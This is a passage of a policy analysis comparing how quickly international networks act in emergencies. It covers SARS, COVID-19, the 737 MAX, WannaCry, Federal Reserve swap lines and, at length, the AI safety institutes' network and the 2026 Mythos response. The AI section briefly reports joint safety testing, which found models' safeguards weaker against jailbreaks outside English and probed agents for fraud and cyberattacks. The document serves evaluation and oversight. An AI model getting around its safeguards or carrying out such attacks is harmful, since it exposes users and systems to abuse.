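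The regulators also had different interests. The FAA had itself approved the MAX, and Boeing is one of America's largest exporters. China was in a trade dispute with the United States, although grounding the MAX idled more planes there than in any other country. It's hard to say how much these interests mattered. But the regulators who acted on thin evidence turned out to be right, since investigators traced both crashes to software that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor.

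Every regulator involved had the legal power to act alone. The FAA issued its emergency order under its own powers, so a lack of authority cannot explain the American delay. It is unclear from the outside whether Trump made the decision or only announced it, but in either case a head of government was no slower than the experts.

The groundings were fast partly because, as with the swap lines, no regulator had to wait for the others to agree. If China had waited for the FAA, its planes would have kept flying for two more days. The regulators cooperated afterwards, when the FAA invited nine foreign authorities to help review how it had certified the plane's flight controls, but they still made separate decisions about letting it fly again. The United States cleared it in November 2020, the European Union in January 2021 and China in December 2021.

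### WannaCry

WannaCry was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It began spreading on Friday 12 May 2017 and infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House. It hit over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals, and some had to cancel operations.

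National computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with attacks, could react at once. The Spanish and American teams published warnings on the first day. Teams could tell each other how the worm spread, which files and network addresses were signs of infection, and which Microsoft update blocked it. The European Union had just set up a network linking its members' teams, and those teams used it in a real attack for the first time.

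The teams could not make anyone install the update. Microsoft had released it in March, and the agency that ran the English health service's computer systems had urged trusts to install it that month and again in April, but had no power to order them to. The teams also could not make other parts of government share what they knew. The US National Security Agency had reportedly known about the flaw for years and kept it secret for its own use, until hackers stole its method of exploiting the flaw and published it.

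Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old security researcher in England, stopped most of the WannaCry worm's spread about seven hours after it began. He noticed that the worm tried to contact a nonsense web address, and he registered it for about $10 to track infections. He didn't know that the worm would shut itself down if it reached the address.

Wilkinson and colleagues credit Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre with coordinating the response to WannaCry, which is plausible. They also describe the informal sharing of information as agile and effective, but that is hard to reconcile with their own account, in which some NHS trusts switched off their systems because central advice hadn't reached them early enough. Since the lucky purchase of a domain name did so much to end the attack, nobody can tell how well the network would have coped without it. They are more convincing when they argue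 that the attack led to reforms in Britain but few international ones because no international body had jurisdiction.

Governments were slower to say who was responsible. The United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea together in December, 221 days after the attack began.

### Comparing the four cases

| | SARS | COVID-19 | 737 MAX | WannaCry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular contact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though partly new |
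| Shared norms | Yes | Yes, but the experts split | Yes, but not on how much proof to require | Yes |
| Authority to act alone | For laboratory work | To sound the alarm, but not to contain the virus | Yes | To warn, but not to make anyone update |
| Agreement in advance | A model from influenza | A detailed treaty | None to ground planes together | Partial |
| First joint or parallel action | Global alert 12 days after the report from Hanoi | Alert to governments after 5 days, emergency declared after 30 | Groundings after 28 to 85 hours | Warnings the same day |
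| Main delay | Access to Guangdong | Information from China, then national governments | The FAA's wait for evidence | Owners who had not updated |

Regular contact and shared norms weren't enough to ensure fast coordination in these emergencies, just as they weren't for banking rules. They may still be necessary, but officials had both in all four cases, so these cases provide no evidence of what happens without them. An agreement in advance doesn't seem necessary, because aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX without one, and having one wasn't enough to ensure fast coordination on COVID-19.

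Legal authority is the explanation for speed that best fits the record, as it was in banking. Officials usually ran laboratory tests, published warnings and grounded planes quickly because they didn't need anyone's permission. They had to wait when they needed someone else to open a province to visitors, close schools or update a hospital's computers. The FAA is the main exception, and it shows that an agency with full authority may still wait if it isn't convinced that it needs to act.

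Access to information mattered too. Everyone knew about the plane crash within hours. In the two epidemics, one government held the most important facts and had reasons to withhold them, and trust between scientists abroad could not make up for the lack of access.

These four famous cases don't prove much. If nine in ten international networks hold regular meetings, four cases picked at random would all have them about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), even if meetings made no difference to speed. The row on authority also depends on what counts as the action. In January 2020, WHO had full authority to declare an emergency but almost none to stop the virus. Anyone choosing between these definitions now knows how the pandemic turned out, which may influence the choice.

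A better test would examine every emergency that reached one network over several years, including those that officials handled so well that few people heard of them. There are plenty of cases in health. WHO and its partners investigated 538 outbreaks of international concern in 132 countries from January 1998 to March 2002.

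## From the 1990s to 2026: how legal independence helps central banks act, and pressure on it

In the autumn of 2008 the Federal Reserve lent hundreds of billions of dollars abroad without a vote in Congress. Existing law gave its officials the power to make the loans, and, separately, the president could not fire its governors merely because he disliked them. People often attribute the lending to the Fed's independence without distinguishing between the two. Since 2025 President Trump has been testing the protection against firing. His Treasury has also shown that politicians can lend abroad quickly when they have the legal power.

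### What the laws of the 1990s protect

New Zealand passed its central bank law in 1989. The Maastricht Treaty, which European governments signed in 1992, required every country that wanted to adopt the euro to have an independent central bank. Britain handed control of interest rates to the Bank of England in 1997, and Japan's new central bank law took effect in 1998.

The main argument for these laws came from economics. Suppose each point of inflation above what people expected lowers unemployment by half a point. Workers and employers expect 2% inflation and set wages to match. A government facing an election lets inflation reach 5%, and unemployment falls by 1.5 points. At the next wage round everybody expects 5%, so unemployment returns to where it was and inflation stays at 5%. Officials who don't face voters have less reason to try this, so people are more likely to believe them when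 they promise 2%.

The laws mostly protect terms of office, freedom from instructions, and budgets. Members of the ECB's executive board serve a single eight-year term, and Federal Reserve governors serve up to fourteen years. The European treaties forbid the ECB from taking instructions from any government. Both institutions pay their costs out of their own income, so no legislature can punish them by cutting their budgets.

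Politicians usually kept some control over the goal. New Zealand's government publicly agreed an inflation target with the governor and could dismiss him for missing it. In Britain, the chancellor still sets the target.

None of this settles who should decide whether a foreign country gets dollars, and many countries treat foreign exchange separately from interest rates. The Bank of Japan, for example, sets interest rates independently, but the finance minister decides when to support the yen, and the bank trades as the minister's agent.

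### Who has to approve a swap line

| | Federal Reserve | ECB | Reserve Bank of India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Federal Reserve Act, section 14 | Statute of the ECB, Article 23 | Reserve Bank of India Act 1934 |
| Who decides | The FOMC, or a subcommittee of three if the FOMC delegates | The Governing Council, made up of the executive board and the euro countries' central bank governors | The bank, but the national cabinet approved the 2019 line with Japan |
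| Government's part | The chair consults the treasury secretary | A finance minister and a European commissioner may attend but not vote | Under section 7, it can give the bank directions |

The swap line between India and Japan went through more steps. The two prime ministers announced the $75 billion line in October 2018. India's cabinet approved it in January 2019, and the two central banks signed it at the end of February, with the Bank of Japan again acting for Japan's finance minister. The process took four months, though there was no panic at the time and it could probably have gone faster.

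The Federal Reserve's authority has limits too. During the crisis, some people suggested that it open a swap line with the IMF, which would have passed the dollars on to emerging economies. According to Sheets and colleagues, this would have needed explicit authorisation from Congress.

Congress also helped the Federal Reserve expand the swap lines it did open. The dollars it creates for a swap end up in commercial banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve, and too much money in those accounts pushes the overnight interest rate below its target. Sheets and colleagues say this at first limited how far the lines could grow. The bank rescue law of October 2008 let the Federal Reserve pay interest on those balances, which gave banks less reason to lend the money at low rates. Ten days after the law passed, the Federal Reserve began removing the limits on its largest swap lines. The central bankers'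 boldest step therefore relied partly on legislation, which people often contrast with it as slow.

### Agreement first, approval afterwards

In 2008 the governors usually settled the matter before the required votes took place. In *This Time Is Different?*, her chapter on the crisis, Sahasrabuddhe reports that even the governors' senior staff often did not know about these informal agreements at first. The governors then sought their institutions' support, partly to avoid going back on their word.

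Bernanke did much of his planning in a group of four, with Vice Chairman Donald Kohn, New York Fed president Timothy Geithner, and Governor Kevin Warsh. American law requires a meeting to be open when four or more members of the Federal Reserve's Board attend. Geithner was not a Board member, so the group included only three, and the rule did not apply. Bernanke kept the other governors informed over lunch and by email. In Japan, Shirakawa called an extraordinary meeting in the middle of the night, and the swap line was working within days without a leak.

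This order saves time because a committee can vote on a finished proposal instead of starting a negotiation. Secrecy also has a practical purpose, since news that a central bank is asking for dollars could start a run. But a committee that votes no embarrasses its chair in front of a foreign partner, so the approval is a weaker check than it appears. It still has some effect, since the argument over the first lines delayed them for weeks in 2007.

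### The democratic objection

Gerald O'Driscoll, a former Dallas Fed official, called the swap lines "troublesome in a democracy". Other critics complained that neither Congress nor the White House had approved them. In July 2009 Alan Grayson, a Democratic congressman, asked Bernanke which foreign banks had received the money, and Bernanke answered, "I don't know." The answer was reasonable, because foreign central banks had chosen the final borrowers, but Grayson understandably found it unsatisfactory.

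Paul Tucker, the Bank of England official who helped arrange joint action in 2008, set out the broader problem in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). He accepts that elected politicians should sometimes hand power to officials they can't easily control, mainly when the politicians would otherwise be tempted to break their own promises. His conditions are that the legislature sets a clear goal the public can monitor, that the officials don't make big choices about who in society gains and who loses, and that lawmakers decide in advance what happens when an emergency takes an agency to the limits of its powers.

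The 2008 swap lines do poorly on these tests. Congress has given the Federal Reserve goals for American jobs and prices, and its officials could fairly argue that a collapse in Europe would hurt both. But Congress had not told them how to choose between Mexico and India, and the governments they turned down had nowhere to appeal. Kohn later said that the decision put the FOMC in the "uncomfortable" position of judging other countries' policies.

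Its defenders can point out that foreign central banks repaid in full and usually paid a higher interest rate than American banks did to borrow from the Federal Reserve. By 2010 the FOMC had begun to see secrecy as a danger to itself. Its communications director warned that anything it kept secret would feed speculation in Congress. When the lines reopened that May, the Federal Reserve published the contracts and began reporting the amounts weekly. A law passed in July ordered an audit of the Federal Reserve's crisis lending, and in December the Federal Reserve released the details of individual loans.

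Repayment is good evidence that the loans were safe, but it doesn't show who should have chosen the borrowers. Publishing the details in 2010 came too late to affect the 2008 decision. The permanent lines of 2013 are easier to defend against Tucker's objection, because the FOMC chose the five partners in a calm period and the list was public, but Congress still had no vote on it. Wang (2026), in *The Federal Reserve as the World’s Unofficial Central Bank*, writes that the Federal Reserve took on this global role "quietly".

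### Pressure on the Federal Reserve since 2025

In August 2025 Trump announced he was firing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038, over alleged false statements about her mortgages. Cook denies the allegations and says the president wants to force interest rates down. The law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause".

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay, because Trump had not given her enough notice or a chance to respond, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). On the same day it held that presidents may fire the heads of independent agencies other than the Federal Reserve at will, even where a law requires cause, as Fortune (2026) reported.

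The exception matters because it limits how quickly a president can replace the Board's members. One of the seven seats comes up every two years, so if nobody leaves early, a president who can only fill vacancies gets two seats in a four-year term, two short of a majority. A president who could fire governors at will could replace all seven as fast as the Senate confirmed successors.

But the Court did not decide whether Cook's alleged conduct would count as cause for removal, and a footnote left Trump free to try again with a proper process. In October he set up a committee of inquiry made up of his top economic adviser and two other people he had picked for government posts. Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made and said she would not attend, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). As of early December,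 the hearing was scheduled for December 14 (Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026)).

Warsh, the fourth member of Bernanke's planning group, succeeded Jerome Powell as chair in May 2026. At his confirmation hearing in April, he said the Federal Reserve should not be strictly independent in international finance, according to Axios' *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break* (2026). On 1 July he said that the central bank would stay independent and bring inflation down, which probably ruled out the rate cuts Trump wanted (ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026)). These positions are compatible, since the Federal Reserve could keep full control of interest rates while the government gains more say over whom the central bank lends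 to abroad.

By August the two areas had begun to conflict. On 31 July the US Treasury and Japan's finance ministry together bought yen to support the currency. Two days later the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the Federal Reserve should raise the $60 billion limit on what each foreign authority can borrow against US Treasury bonds. Japan then said it planned to use such loans to buy more yen. Money, Banking and Financial Markets' *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (2026) objected that the Federal Reserve had created these loans to relieve shortages of dollars, and that a higher limit would give a foreign government short-term control over the size of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet.

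The FOMC's three-member subcommittee can raise the limit, although a majority of the full committee can take that power back. A small group can decide quickly, but a treasury secretary also has fewer people in it to persuade.

Treasury pressure on the Fed over foreign lending predates the current administration. In early 1995 the FOMC agreed to support President Clinton's rescue of Mexico. Alfred Broaddus, who ran the Richmond Fed, accepted that the plan was legal but told his colleagues, "I guess I just see it as a raid on our independence".

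### Doubts abroad

European officials began asking in March 2025 whether they could rely on the Federal Reserve for dollars in the next crisis. A refusal seemed very unlikely, but some thought the Trump administration might pressure the Fed into withholding them, according to The News International's *Some European officials weigh if they can rely on Fed for dollars*. Euro-area banks get about 17% of their funding in dollars.

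By May the ECB's supervisors were pressing banks about their dollar needs (Cyprus Mail, 2025). The ECB's vice-president, Luis de Guindos, said that month that he had no doubt the Federal Reserve would keep providing dollars. In July Powell told an ECB conference that the Federal Reserve had no plans to change how it provided them (The Standard's *Top asset manager DWS warns of global risks*).

Worry about losing the Fed's swap lines continued into November 2025, when Reuters reported that officials at the ECB and several other central banks were discussing whether to pool their own dollars as an alternative. The talks were among staff and had not reached top policymakers, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Weighs Pooling Dollars to Reduce Reliance on Fed* (2025). One ECB supervisor said that losing the swap lines was not a "first-order worry" (The Standard's *European officials consider pooling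 dollars to lessen Fed reliance after Trump shocks*).

A pool of reserves would help in a small crisis but probably not in one like 2008. The ECB alone borrowed more than $310 billion at the peak, while it and the euro area's national central banks held only about $200 billion in foreign currency. Central banks also keep much of their dollar reserves in US Treasury bonds. They might have to sell these bonds to fill the pool during a panic, when everyone else wanted cash too.

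Money, Banking and Financial Markets argued in August 2025 that the Federal Reserve itself had no apparent reason to end the lending lines, since they protect American markets from trouble abroad. The officials fear that someone outside the Federal Reserve will make the decision.

### The Treasury's swap for Argentina

The US Treasury can lend abroad from its own Exchange Stabilization Fund, worth about $220 billion. Under the Gold Reserve Act of 1934, the treasury secretary needs only the president's approval to use it. President Clinton turned to the fund in January 1995, after Congress resisted his request for loan guarantees for Mexico.

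In September 2025, investors were selling the Argentine peso ahead of elections in which President Javier Milei, an ally of Trump, needed a good result.

| Date in 2025 | Days since the offer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | 0 | Bessent says publicly that all options for helping Argentina are on the table |
| 24 September | 2 | He says the two sides are negotiating a $20 billion swap line |
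| 9 October | 17 | He announces the terms of the swap, and the Treasury buys pesos in the market |
| 20 October | 28 | Argentina's central bank announces that it has signed the agreement |
| 26 October | 34 | Milei's party wins the elections |

The Treasury took longer to arrange support for Argentina than the three days the Federal Reserve needed after Lehman failed, but much less than the 119 days the Fed took to approve its first swap line in 2007. The Treasury also had to work out terms with a country that had defaulted repeatedly. Bessent said in January 2026 that Argentina had repaid what it drew.

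A political executive with delegated authority can therefore act about as quickly as many technocrats. But the choice to help Argentina was openly political. Twelve days before the vote, Trump said that American help depended on Milei's side doing well. A central bank that lent on such terms would soon struggle to claim that it made its choices on economic grounds.

In April 2026 Bessent said that many Gulf allies had also asked for swap lines. According to *What swap, Gulf?* (Lichfield and Rajaobelina-Phipps, 2026), the administration was considering using the Treasury's fund for them. The United Arab Emirates wanted a line from the Federal Reserve, which its trade minister called "an elite matter" unrelated to a bailout. OMFIF's *US-UAE swap would be political, not financial* (2026) pointed out that the country had plenty of dollars and concluded that it wanted a sign of American support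 while under attack from Iran.

By mid-June there was still no deal. *Dollar swaps were once emergency lifelines for foreign powers* (Bove, 2026) cites researchers at the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, who warn that governments will hold fewer dollars if emergency access to them comes to depend on politics.

### How much of the speed comes from independence

Officials can act quickly without legal independence. The Bank of England had little of it in 1964, when it raised $3 billion in about a day, and Bessent had none in 2025. Independence also does not guarantee speed. The Federal Reserve was as independent during the four months of hesitation in 2007 as it was after Lehman failed. In all these cases, officials acted once they had the legal power and wanted to use it.

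Independence should matter most when help for foreigners is unpopular. Delegated authority let the Federal Reserve more than double its swap lines on the day the House rejected the bank rescue. Governors who could lose their jobs over a foreign loan might have been more cautious. This is plausible, but 2008 did not really test it, since accounts of the crisis don't describe any line that the administration opposed. The two cabinet members Bernanke consulted about the emerging-market lines agreed with his list of four countries and thought there probably shouldn't be more.

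Most of the speed in 2008 therefore came from powers that Congress had granted long before, and from politicians' willingness to let the Federal Reserve use them. Independence probably did less to speed up the response than to keep electoral politics out of the choice of borrowers and convince foreign central banks that they could get dollars in the next crisis. A request from the ECB during a serious trade dispute with the United States would be a much harder test of that independence.

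## Since 2023: what the AI safety institutes' network is and what its members may do

Central banks could lend quickly in 2008 because the law already let them. AI safety institutes have much less legal authority, and their network is only two years old. They can test an unreleased model if its developer agrees, and report what they find, but almost none can order anyone to do anything.

Britain and the United States set up the first two institutes in 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. In April 2024 they signed an agreement to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and transfer staff, according to Michelle Donelan's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

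The wider network launched in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since then, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, but all four were still outside the network when it met in July 2026.

China's absence from the network matters most. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it came out in June 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Members can test such a model once it is public. But if a Chinese company found a dangerous ability in a model it hadn't released, members would depend on China to tell them, much as WHO did with the pneumonia in Guangdong. The network has no channel for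 exchanging warnings with China, though Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, told CEPA he could imagine sharing them about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

### What the network has produced

The institutes began joint testing in November 2024, when experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. In early 2025 the network tested two more open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, the testers found that the models' safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. In July 2025 the members tested whether AI agents, which do tasks by themselves, would leak sensitive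 information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

These three exercises took place within about eight months and gave the staff practice in working together. But the institutes chose the dates and mostly used publicly available models, so the staff didn't practise working against a deadline or handling a company's secrets.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a new focus on the science of measuring AI, and announces that Britain will become the network's coordinator. The United States had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that change, he complained that people had used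 national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. His department probably found it easier to stay in a network focused on measurement.

As coordinator, Britain led the drafting of the network's first best-practice guidance, which the members completed in July 2026. The guidance is for outside organisations that test AI models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance on choosing what to test, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping logs and fixing errors.

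Common methods like these could save time in an emergency. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. One that allows ten attempts, and counts the task as done if any attempt succeeds, will report 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). Without agreed settings, the two institutes could spend days working out that their results don't conflict.

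The guidance came twenty months after the network's launch. Bank supervisors took about as long to produce the Concordat, so the institutes' pace was normal for technical officials writing principles that placed little burden on anyone.

### Meetings and methods

Central bank governors meet in Basel every two months. The institutes' network met in San Diego in December 2025, planned its next meeting for an AI summit in India, and met in Seoul in July 2026. The San Diego and Seoul meetings took place alongside large AI research conferences, and company representatives joined some of the discussions. This is a sensible way to improve testing methods, but the governors' private dinners are better suited to admitting problems at home.

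The network's public accounts describe these meetings mainly as technical workshops and give little detail about who attended. Even if every institute sent its head, the heads have had little time to get to know each other. Three people ran the US centre between April and August 2026, and the UK institute got an interim director in September 2025. American staff also missed an early chance to meet their counterparts in February 2025, when the Trump administration left the US institute out of its delegation to the Paris AI summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

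The British and American staff have much closer ties with each other. They have worked together to find weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and in July 2026 they jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. Bradley called their partnership "very robust". If trust helps officials coordinate faster, these two groups should benefit well before the full network does.

Members also agree on much about how to evaluate AI. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of consensus from the San Diego meeting. For example, testers should set clear objectives, let others repeat their work, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures.

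But the members did not agree on whether a test should be based on a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. This could cause delay in a crisis, because two institutes might agree that a model completed 60% of a set of research tasks and still disagree about whether anyone should worry. Aviation regulators had the same problem with the 737 MAX.

The institutes also have different jobs. The UK institute exists to help governments understand the risks. The US centre tests for risks too, but *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, also gives it the task of representing American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) listed encouraging the adoption of American AI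 abroad and tracking competition with China among the centre's main areas of work. If a British test suggested that an American model should come off the market, the centre's staff might agree with the science, but their instructions would give them a reason to resist the conclusion.

### What the institutes can order

| | Place in government | Access to unreleased models | Power over companies |
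|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office, after the government broke up the science and technology ministry in July 2026 | Companies give it voluntarily | None |
| US centre | Commerce Department, within NIST | Companies give it voluntarily | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | The Commission can demand it for models on the EU market | The Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine its developer |

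The EU's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it can order what the other institutes can only recommend. But the EU's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. It's unclear how much the Commission could do if an American company used a new model only in its own laboratory to speed up its research.

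Most other members are even further from having such powers. Singapore's institute is part of a university research centre, South Korea's belongs to a government research institute, and France's links several existing agencies. Each would have to persuade a ministry to act.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the US federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. No statute sets out the centre's responsibilities either. Its tests seem to have had little influence on the administration's decision to restrict two of Anthropic's models in 2026.

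The UK institute can't give orders either, but it has better access to people who can. Transformer reports that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office, announced in July 2026 in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, also brought it closer to the prime minister's staff.

The institutes have little legal independence, at least in Britain and the United States. President Trump has so far failed to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve, but in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, the head of the US centre, four days after he started. Transformer says this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked.

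### The US centre in November 2026

The US centre now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Commerce Department explained that Trump had ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the US centre for AI safety had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Official documents support some of these claims more firmly than others.

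Nobody disputes that the director's post is vacant. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. In August the congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was also acting as the centre's director. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

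The halt in publishing may have been only partial. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. Yet the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2 that it had completed on 8 July, and later that month it published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both models are Chinese, so the order may have applied mainly to American ones, or officials may have made exceptions. Khanna's complaint in August was narrower than the press reports. He objected that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

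The evidence for the White House's role comes mostly from unnamed officials. The Associated Press relied on two former officials. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior staff would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to a senior Commerce Department official, Lutnick had already invited the two men in April to help run the centre. In November, the centre's web page still described Kratsios's office as one of several bodies it coordinates with.

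Closer ties to the White House could help in an emergency by giving the centre a shorter route to someone with the authority to act. Supporters of the change also hope it will bring more money. But foreign institutes would have more reason to wonder whether politics had affected a warning from the centre, or a decision not to issue one. European officials have had similar doubts about the Federal Reserve.

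The centre is also small. It gets $10 million a year from Congress, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget by the Associated Press's estimate. Transformer estimates that the UK institute's budget is almost six times the centre's, because it also counts a $10 million loan to the centre, spread over two years. According to NIST (2026), two of the centre's teams were not hiring at the end of September, including the one that manages its agreements with AI companies.

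### Agreements signed in advance

The institutes have signed many agreements for such new bodies, and the ones with companies have probably mattered most so far. The US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that its staff could see what the models could do without them.

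Because these agreements are already in place, the centre doesn't have to negotiate testing access from scratch each time a company finishes a new model.

The agreements between governments are looser. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the two countries will work on common security standards and regularly exchange information on what new models can do, what risks they pose and how to test them. It says they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, although Britain had agreed to joint testing and staff transfers with the United States in 2024.

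Central banks agree on the price of a swap line, the length of the loan and the accounts in advance. A similar agreement between AI institutes would specify which test result counts as a warning, who must be told, how soon, and what each side would then do. The public descriptions of Britain's agreements with the United States and Canada include none of this. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for reporting an outbreak, but China's delays in 2020 showed that deadlines achieve little when a government prefers to wait.

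### What the institutes can tell each other

At the network's first meeting, members promised to share research, test results, ways of interpreting them and technical tools "as appropriate". In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) tried to work out what would be appropriate. Her paper is one researcher's proposal and doesn't describe the institutes' rules, but it shows clearly why sharing is difficult.

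Thurnherr starts with information that would be useful to share and asks two questions about it:

1. Could it contain sensitive or proprietary material?
2. If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI, or threaten national security?

If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share it. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. Otherwise they should decide case by case.

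| Decision | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons from running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed testing methods, forecasts of what AI will be able to do, results on models after their release |
| Withhold from the network | Results on models before their release, access to those models, company secrets, detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

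Part of the problem is that a secret is more likely to leak when more members know it. If each institute has a 2% chance of leaking a given secret, the chance of a leak is about 4% when two institutes know it and about 18% when all ten do (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

The bigger difficulty is that companies can stop cooperating with the institutes, whereas the Federal Reserve needs no company's permission to lend dollars. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and says it depended on access to the companies' unpublished tools and safeguard details. If the institute passed such details to nine other governments, a company could refuse to show it the next model.

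Most leading AI companies are American, so most of the network's members know only what the British and American institutes tell them about unreleased models. Thurnherr accepts that sharing more results would build trust with the other members. She expects the balance between sharing and withholding to change if the two institutes gain legal power to demand information, since they would then depend less on the companies' goodwill.

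Some members favor more openness. The Canadian institute has argued for as much transparency as possible about how and why institutes test models, but it would withhold details that could help with a cyberattack, a jailbreak or a weapon.

Government secrecy limits sharing as well. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. According to Budd's letter, the NSA's director decides when to share the results with AI developers and researchers. The US centre now describes itself as leading unclassified evaluations. Some of the most worrying American findings may therefore come from an agency outside the institutes' network.

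The British and Canadian governments can avoid part of this by sending sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, as their October agreement provides. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Four of the network's ten members belong to it, but the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea do not.

Suppose the UK institute tested an American company's unreleased model and found that it could do most of the company's research by itself. Under Thurnherr's scheme, the institute would not share that result with the network, though Britain could tell the United States, and perhaps Canada and Australia. If the institute decided that the case justified it, it might be able to give the other members a general forecast that such automation was close. The EU's AI Office, which has the strongest legal powers of any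 member, would not see the result. It could demand documents from a company that sold models in Europe, but only if it knew what to ask for.

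## April to December 2026: who responded first to new AI dangers

In early April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it held back from public release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software security flaws. Within days, finance officials in the United States and Canada were discussing the model with their banks. Britain's AI Security Institute had published test results by 20 April. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in May to hold talks on AI, but they did not announce a way of warning each other about incidents until late September.

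The technocrats responded first, but most of what they did quickly was talk. Officials in other countries mainly needed access to the model, which no central bank or AI institute outside the United States could give them.

### Emergency meetings about Mythos

Anthropic said its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw would have let a malicious website read a visitor's data from another site, such as a bank's. The company gave the model to about 40 organisations, most of them American, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

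In the week of 6 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. According to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*, people familiar with the meeting thought Powell's presence was significant because Federal Reserve chairs usually keep their distance from the Treasury. The Bank of Canada met its banks on 10 April. By 13 April, the Bank of England had put Anthropic's Mythos on the agenda for two meetings with financial firms, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026).

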